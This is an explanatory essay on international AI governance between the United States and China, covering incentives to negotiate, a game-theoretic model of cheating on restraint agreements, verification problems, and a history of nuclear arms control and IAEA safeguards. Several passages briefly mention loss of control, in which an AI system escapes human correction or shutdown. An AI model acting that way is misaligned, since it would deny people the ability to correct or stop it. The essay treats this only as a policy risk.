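# International AI governance between democratic and authoritarian states

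## Why states negotiate over AI and why they hold back

International AI governance is the rules, institutions and routine contacts through which states jointly shape the development and use of artificial intelligence. It includes binding treaties, which create legal duties for the states that ratify them, and soft law, which covers declarations, principles and pledges without legal force. It also includes simpler arrangements, such as a phone line between two governments. Most of it dates from the past decade.

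The states involved compete over AI and also differ over how to govern people. Rulers in democratic states face free elections and legal limits on their power, while rulers in authoritarian states face neither, or only a show of them. Many states fall between the two. Democratic governments often disagree with one another about AI, as do authoritarian ones, so neither group forms a bloc.

The hardest bargaining concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two countries build nearly all of those models.

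### Who leads

The United States leads in AI and China is second, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang put the lead of American laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at six to nine months. He also estimated that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed it partly on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad or giving access to them. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

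A gap measured in percentage points and one measured in months can both be right, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a model half a year old may trail by only a few points. A Chinese state paper has a reason to prefer the percentage, while counting in months suits a writer urging Americans to pull further ahead. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap is "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

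*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If both governments promised to restrain frontier development, Beijing would have to restrain many more firms than Washington, including some that are not yet well known.

Other states also have influence. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and the European Union regulates a market that no large company wants to leave. But a limit on frontier AI that left out either the United States or China would miss some of the developers it most needs to cover, and neither country is likely to accept limits that don't apply to the other.

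### What governments want from talks

Some dangers from AI cross borders even if no one intends them to. The one that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system out of control in one country could act through networks and machines in all the others. Before Xi Jinping, China's president, met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. At the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should maintain human control over AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Xi's phrase is loose enough that a government could use it to mean that engineers must be able to switch a model off, or that the model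 must stay in line with official policy.

American officials have talked more about misuse. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the two countries would draw up best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don’t get a hold of these models" (quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). His remark came amid concern about cyberattacks. Lawder reported for Reuters during the summit that Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed major software vulnerabilities. Biological weapons raise the same worry, since a capable model might give a small group skills its members lack. Misuse is probably the easiest risk for the two countries to cooperate on, because neither falls behind the other by keeping a model away from terrorists.

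Another motive for negotiating is fear of the AI race itself. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and advised both sides to check the brakes before setting off, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. On this view, each country cuts corners because it expects the other to, and both would be safer if they slowed down together.

Countries without frontier laboratories mostly want access to models, chips and training. China has taken up their cause. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Besides making access fairer, China stands to gain influence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt. A country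 that relies on Chinese models has some reason to support Chinese ideas about rules. Spreading these models is in tension with the worry about misuse, because criminals can download them too.

Prestige is another reason to negotiate. Bessent called the United States and China the "AI superpowers", according to Semafor, and Xi spoke of both as major countries in AI. For Beijing, meeting the United States as an equal to discuss such a closely watched technology has some value even if the talks produce no results.

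States may also negotiate to slow a rival down, a motive officials see more readily in the other side than in themselves. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told The Daily Signal in May 2026 that the United States wanted guardrails but also wanted to keep its advantage, and he described a "competing tension" between the two. A state that is behind may favour limits that hold the leader back, while the leader may favour limits that preserve its lead. An agreement can still hold despite these motives, but each side will read the other's proposals with them in mind.

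One reason to hold back is the fear that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump gave this warning at talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Some American politicians and analysts think even talking to China could backfire, and those who favour talks are still wary of trusting it.

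### The forms an agreement can take

States that want to cooperate can choose from a familiar set of tools, most of them older than AI.

| Form | What states undertake | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incident channel | To give warning and to answer when the other side calls | Washington–Moscow line, 1963 |
| Scientific panel | To let experts write a common account of the evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1988 |
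| Shared standards | To test or describe products in the same way | International Telecommunication Union, 1865 |
| Declaration or pledge | To state an intention, without legal force | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
| Binding treaty | To accept legal duties | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 |
| Inspectorate | To admit outsiders who check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 |
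| Joint laboratory | To pool money and researchers | CERN, the European physics laboratory, 1954 |

A hotline is a modest confidence-building measure that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a regular AI dialogue, according to China's state news agency Xinhua. Scientific panels now cover AI too, through the United Nations. These forms of cooperation can also be combined. For example, a treaty may set up an inspectorate, which will need standards to inspect against.

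AI agreements differ in how much each side must trust the other. A government gains almost nothing by ignoring a hotline, but it might gain a great deal by signing a treaty that caps the power of AI models and then secretly training a stronger one. Agreements of that sort need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping its word.

### The temptation to cheat

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to see how good the checking has to be. Take two states that have agreed to restrain their AI development. In every period each one either keeps to the agreement or races. Four quantities describe a state's position, all in the same arbitrary units of benefit:

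- R is its payoff per period when both states restrain themselves.
- T is its payoff per period when it cheats and the other has not noticed.
- P is its payoff per period when both race.
- d is the discount factor, the weight that it gives to the next period compared with this one. With d = 0.9, a benefit one period away counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now.

Suppose each state prefers racing alone (payoff T) to joint restraint (R), and joint restraint to a joint race (P). Suppose also that cheating stays hidden for k periods, after which the other state abandons the agreement and both race permanently.

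A state that keeps its word forever receives R in every period. Adding these up with the discount gives

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats receives T for k periods and P in every period after that. Its total is

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P·d^k / (1 − d).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves

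R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k,

and collecting the terms in d^k gives the condition for restraint to hold:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator on the right is what a cheating state gains per period while undetected, and the denominator is what it loses per period once the other side finds out. The left side shrinks as detection takes longer. Taking logarithms gives an upper limit on the detection delay, k ≤ ln[(T − R)/(T − P)] / ln d.

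Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. If cheating yields T = 5, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5, and the agreement can survive a delay of about 6.6 periods. If cheating yields T = 9, the fraction rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the limit drops to about 2.7 periods. Once T passes 21, even a one-period delay is too long. Impatience also lowers the limit. With T = 5, reducing d to 0.8 cuts it from 6.6 periods to 3.1.

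These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured what cheating on an AI agreement would be worth to Washington or Beijing, and a period could be a month or a year. Whatever the real figures, the more a state could gain by cheating, the faster the other side must detect it for the agreement to hold. Many people in the field believe that the first country to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. For a government that believes this, T is very high, and an inspection scheme good enough for an ordinary arms treaty may be much too slow.

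More detailed models agree that slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same logic to reach a more hopeful conclusion. A state under verification could still break out of an agreement suddenly, but its rival would see this and restart its own development at once, so the state that cheated would struggle to get far ahead.

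The formula assumes that detection is certain after k periods, but real intelligence services miss violations and raise false alarms. It also assumes that the injured side will go back to racing, although racing costs money and revives the danger that led to the agreement. Finally, it assumes that the injured side can still catch up. If k periods of secret work produce a decisive lead, the cheat's payoff never drops back to P, so the threat of renewed racing does not deter cheating.

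*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country has to respond to another's secret advance. In its example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute, and by month 24 catching up would take 5.74 months. Deterring such a project therefore requires more and more monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumptions, many of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the overall trend deserves more weight than the specific dates.

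One result is that if the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On this reasoning, a large American advantage in chips makes a pause easier to police, but it also gives China less reason to sign, since the pause would preserve China's disadvantage.

### When both sides would rather hold back

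A government that takes loss of control seriously might not want to race even if it could do so unnoticed, because its own system could be the one that escapes. For such a government, mutual restraint (R) is worth more than racing alone (T), the reverse of the ranking assumed so far. If both governments feel this way, they are in a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Neither is tempted to cheat, but both may still race because each doubts that the other will hold back.

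The decision here depends on S, the payoff to a state that restrains itself while its rival races. The formula above omits S because it considers only the side that cheats. In a single round with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, restraint is the better choice if a government thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If restraining alone is much worse, with S = −4, the government must be at least 83 percent sure. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint, but each lacks assurance that the other will hold back. Hotlines, visits and advance notice can supply some of that assurance more cheaply than a full inspection scheme.

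*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it would be only slightly bad by comparison, both race, especially when neither is far ahead. If they think it would be far worse, both pause without any agreement. Between these extremes, there are two other possible outcomes. One, which the paper labels "Trust", is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

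Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint. Much of their evidence is expert statements and opinion polls, which reveal little about how Xi or Trump weighs the risk. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh's work supports the more modest finding that beliefs about danger determine which game the states are playing. They too found a middle range of risk in which racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.

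A government may instead think that a joint race is better than joint restraint. It would then gain nothing from an agreement, however well inspectors policed it. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure in each round, with payoffs of 2 when both players are unsafe and 1 when both are safe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected score only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen sound closer to Deadlock than to a stag hunt. If that is how the president sees it, better verification won't persuade the United States to negotiate, although a change of mind about the danger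 might.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

States rarely let each other carry out inspections, even though inspections could help agreements hold by detecting violations quickly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state.

On their account, any arms agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough that a state would expect to be caught cheating, but not so much about its military that the other side would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If some level of openness meets both requirements, an agreement is possible. If the openness needed to prove compliance is already dangerous, no agreement will work, even though both sides would be better off with one.

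Coe and Vaynman show that without that conflict, a deal would be possible no matter how great the temptation to cheat. The formula above gives the same result, because with perfect monitoring k is zero and the left side equals 1, so the condition holds for any T as long as R is larger than P.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. At the time, the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow his regime, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

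Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where any spy could see it. Aircraft came from factories that also served civilian customers, so limits on them would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how unprepared its forces were. The Soviet Union and the United States faced a similar problem with medium-range missiles in the early 1980s. They solved it for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty partly by narrowing the inspections. A sensor at a factory gate could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the design of the others. Together, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

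A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use, but it is hard to tell from outside what its chips are doing. The same chips can serve customers, train a forbidden model or do military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma: states may want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. An inspector with enough access to tell permitted from forbidden work might also see trade secrets, data from a domestic surveillance programme or a model's weights (the numbers that make it up, and the thing most worth stealing). Gan's figure of 18.9 months is optimistic in this respect, because it includes only the resources used for monitoring and not this security risk.

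Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease the problem. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state complied, if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Better sensors could let each side watch from a distance, as satellites did for nuclear missiles in fixed silos. The openness of each society also matters, and democratic and authoritarian states differ in how open they are.

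### Whether authoritarian states keep their word

Research only partly supports the common expectation that authoritarian governments break treaties more readily because no independent court, opposition party or free press holds them to a promise. Most studies find that democracies join more international organisations and sign more treaties. There is less evidence on how well governments keep treaties once they have signed, and it is more mixed. Political scientists who sort autocracies by type have found that most types differ little from democracies. The exception is regimes in which one leader dominates a ruling party, which sign more readily than democracies but comply less. China under Xi may be closer to this type than it was twenty years ago.

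Much of the research concerns human rights treaties, which make it hard to compare democracies with autocracies. *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties* points out that democracies by definition comply with many provisions on civil and political rights. A government that already holds free elections does not have to change anything to honour a treaty that requires them, so its compliance is little guide to how it would treat a cap on computing power. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid wrote in 2025 that nobody had systematically investigated how regime type affects compliance, and proposed an experiment with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries. Schmid expects officials in democracies and autocracies to differ most over treaties on social and political reform and least over technical ones, but this is still a prediction. If it holds,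 rules for counting chips may fare better than rules on facial recognition.

Democracies have their own weakness as negotiating partners because elections change their governments. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Chinese negotiators can reasonably ask whether the next president will honour what this one signs. But according to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can create opportunities for arms control between adversaries.

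A state's regime type may matter more for how easily others can check its compliance than for how honest it is. In an open society, journalists, company filings and court cases reveal much of what a foreign government would want to know. In a closed one, a rival has to ask for inspections, which put more secrets at risk, including those that keep the regime in power. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. Coe and Vaynman expect two open rivals to reach arms agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed state.

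## Nuclear weapons, from the failed Baruch Plan to inspections

Nuclear arms control is the longest experience an open society and a closed one have had of checking up on each other. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a scheme for controlling atomic energy, and neither seriously considered the other's. Over the next half-century they settled for smaller agreements and, together with other states, built the inspection system that people now often propose as a model for AI.

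### Why the first plan did not rely on inspectors

In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson recruited five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the federal power agency in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

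Most people who wanted to control the bomb assumed that governments would outlaw it and then send inspectors. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from that idea in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* and unanimously concluded that it would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to keep track of scientists as well as instruments. The job would be too dreary to attract people as expert as the plant's operators, and every visit would amount to an accusation of bad faith.

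The consultants' study, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, therefore proposed moving the dangerous work from states to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority alone would mine uranium, run the plants that produced bomb material and do research on explosives. States could still do other research and operate safer reactors under licence.

This would have made the inspectors' task much simpler. Under a ban, a plant could be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, but under the Authority any such plant in national hands would have been illegal, so its existence alone would have been a warning. The Authority would also have spread its own plants among countries so that no single power would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

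The plan rested on two technical beliefs. The first, that atomic energy required uranium, has held up well. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if the energy could come from clay or iron. The second was that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs, before handing it to states. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

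### Who would have to go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but gave it less to do, leaving much of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added punishment for violations, and in his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action against itself, and Baruch wanted an exception for atomic crimes. He reasoned that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

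Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was a distraction. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, without a UN vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public, which left him little room to compromise.

The order of events mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole control system was working, but the Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its uranium at the start. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that the plan would require it to reveal both at the outset.

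A staged agreement has to leave each side tolerably safe if the process stops halfway. After the Baruch Plan's uranium survey, the United States would still have had all its bombs and would also have known where the Soviet uranium sites were, while the Soviet Union would have gained nothing it could use. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have withdrawn at that point and lost little.

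Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that had the opposite bias. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, when only the United States had any. A newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that states would have six months to pass their own laws against violations, so a Soviet court would try any Soviet official who broke the treaty. The plan also kept the veto. According to another report, *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said in August that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

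On 30 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had not taken part in discussing the draft. The report then went to the Security Council, where Moscow did have a veto, so the Soviet abstention effectively ended the American proposal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

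### Why it failed

The negotiators were partly to blame for the plan's failure. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it, and he chose advisers who knew little about atomic energy. The Soviets also sent confusing signals. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally.

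A second explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. After Hiroshima he had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

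American support for international control was also weak. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Many officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years, which gave them little reason to give it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade ore to catch up soon.

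Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. They put most weight on the structure of the problem, including the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack, and some American generals were arguing for a preventive war at the time.

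This seems right, although historians have far more American than Soviet evidence. Better diplomacy alone would probably still have failed. To make success plausible, Zaidi and Dafoe have to imagine large changes, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two powers being equally strong in conventional and nuclear arms.

### What the same rivals later agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took half a day to deliver and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The hotline used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone because written text gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Its first important use came in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when both navies had ships in the Mediterranean and each government wanted to explain what its ships were doing.

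The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was more ambitious, but most of its burden fell on states without nuclear weapons, which promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In exchange, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the text together because, despite their other disagreements, neither wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany or a dozen new nuclear states.

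The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an unequal bargain, and governments without the bomb have long complained that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. Nearly every state has joined anyway. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts only ten states with no treaty commitment to forgo nuclear weapons: the five recognised powers and five others outside the system. One of these others, North Korea, joined the NPT, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

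The superpowers agreed to limit their own weapons through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Verification of the 1972 agreements relied entirely on what each side could see for itself, chiefly by satellite, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit foreign inspectors to its missile bases. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

However, the SALT limits could cover only what satellites could count. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT therefore froze the number of launchers, and the arms race shifted to warheads as both countries continued to fit several to each missile.

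The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 finally allowed inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, bases and factories, and inspectors checked the lists on site. They watched crews destroy nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, made short-notice visits and kept a continuous watch outside one missile plant in each country for 13 years.

Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to open up Soviet society helped make inspections possible, and nuclear parity probably did too. In 1946, a map of Soviet facilities could have guided an attack that ended the Soviet programme. By 1987, each side had thousands of warheads and could retaliate regardless of what inspectors had seen. The United States also had secrets to protect. It had called for inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but when the Soviet Union began to agree, American intelligence agencies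 and arms manufacturers had second thoughts, and the United States scaled back its demand.

The INF Treaty also shows that detecting a violation does not guarantee a remedy. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the dispute continued until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks, known as safeguards, are much closer to auditing than to spying.

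A state first declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, and inspectors check the building for differences, such as a pipe that does not appear on the drawings.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Over a given period,

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 at the end. If it finds only 108 in its closing inventory, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference might be due to theft, residue in the pipes or an error in the scales.

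The agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. If a seal on a container is still intact at the next inspection, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras monitor areas such as the ponds where power stations store used fuel. During inspections, agency staff check the operator's figures by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

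The IAEA's threshold for alarm over missing nuclear material is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in the process. The agency also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice a loss, based on how long it would take to convert the material for use in a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for noticing a loss |
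|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium, still in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These targets set values for the detection delay in the cheating formula. A cheat needs less time when the material is closer to a bomb, so the delay has to be shorter. The quantities are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

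At large plants, small measurement errors can hide the theft of enough plutonium for many bombs. A factory that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year might measure it with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, inspectors should react only when the missing amount exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A theft would have to be twice as large, 264 kilograms, to have a 95 percent chance of setting off that alarm. By the agency's measure, that is enough for 33 bombs.

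Balancing the books monthly lowers the smallest detectable theft to about 22 kilograms a month, if the error shrinks in proportion to the amount handled. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a patient thief could take less each time. Plants like this therefore also need cameras, seals and permanently stationed inspectors to make up for the limits of the accounts.

### What Iraq was hiding

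Before 1991, this system mainly covered sites that states had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors who checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found it accounted for.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited. One method used calutrons, huge magnetic separators of a type that the Americans had built for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned, and that few people expected anyone to use again. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to seize the reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and quickly turn it into a single bomb.

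The auditors had counted correctly, but even a perfect audit of the declared sites could not reveal undeclared ones. According to Baker, the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although every weapons programme involved either came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq's programme came to light only because of a war.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state with a protocol in force declares much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that now do most enrichment. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, generally on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for tiny particles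 of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

The agency compares all this with satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence services. The tips are useful but awkward, since the states with the best intelligence are often rivals of the state under suspicion.

Baker finds that the strongest verification systems, which include safeguards with an Additional Protocol and the inspections under the INF and later missile treaties, have had no known major failures. Any undetected violations would not be in the record. Only a few serious attempts to cheat under these systems are known, perhaps because the systems deter cheating or because states that intend to cheat don't join. More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but Iran does not.

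### What is left in 2026

Most of the treaties limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals are no longer in force, while the system for preventing other states from acquiring nuclear weapons survives but is under strain.

| Agreement | What it covers | How parties check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Communication in a crisis | No checks needed | No end date |
| NPT, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA safeguards | No end date since a decision in 1995 |
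| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Launcher limits expired in 1977; the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange and on-site inspections | The United States left in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensor network | Never entered into force |
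| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, data exchange and on-site inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so verification had broken down well before the limits expired. When they expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

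Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), on the state broadcaster's site, reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed American obstruction for the treaty's end and said Washington was ready to load more warheads onto existing missiles if it chose to. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

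Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

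China has little reason to accept a cap, because a freeze would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

Safeguards have suffered too. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants in Iran that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors lost track of it. That stockpile contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Other governments deciding how much to show inspectors almost certainly know that the inspected sites were bombed.

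### How far the comparison with AI holds

One objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that software isn't scarce the way uranium is. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium, but stolen model weights can be run on rented chips. In this respect, a finished AI model is close to the case Barnard and colleagues feared, in which anyone could make a dangerous technology from clay.

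Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Baker therefore compares uranium with chips rather than with software, and considers only rules on large-scale training. This makes the analogy much stronger but much narrower, and it offers little help with models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

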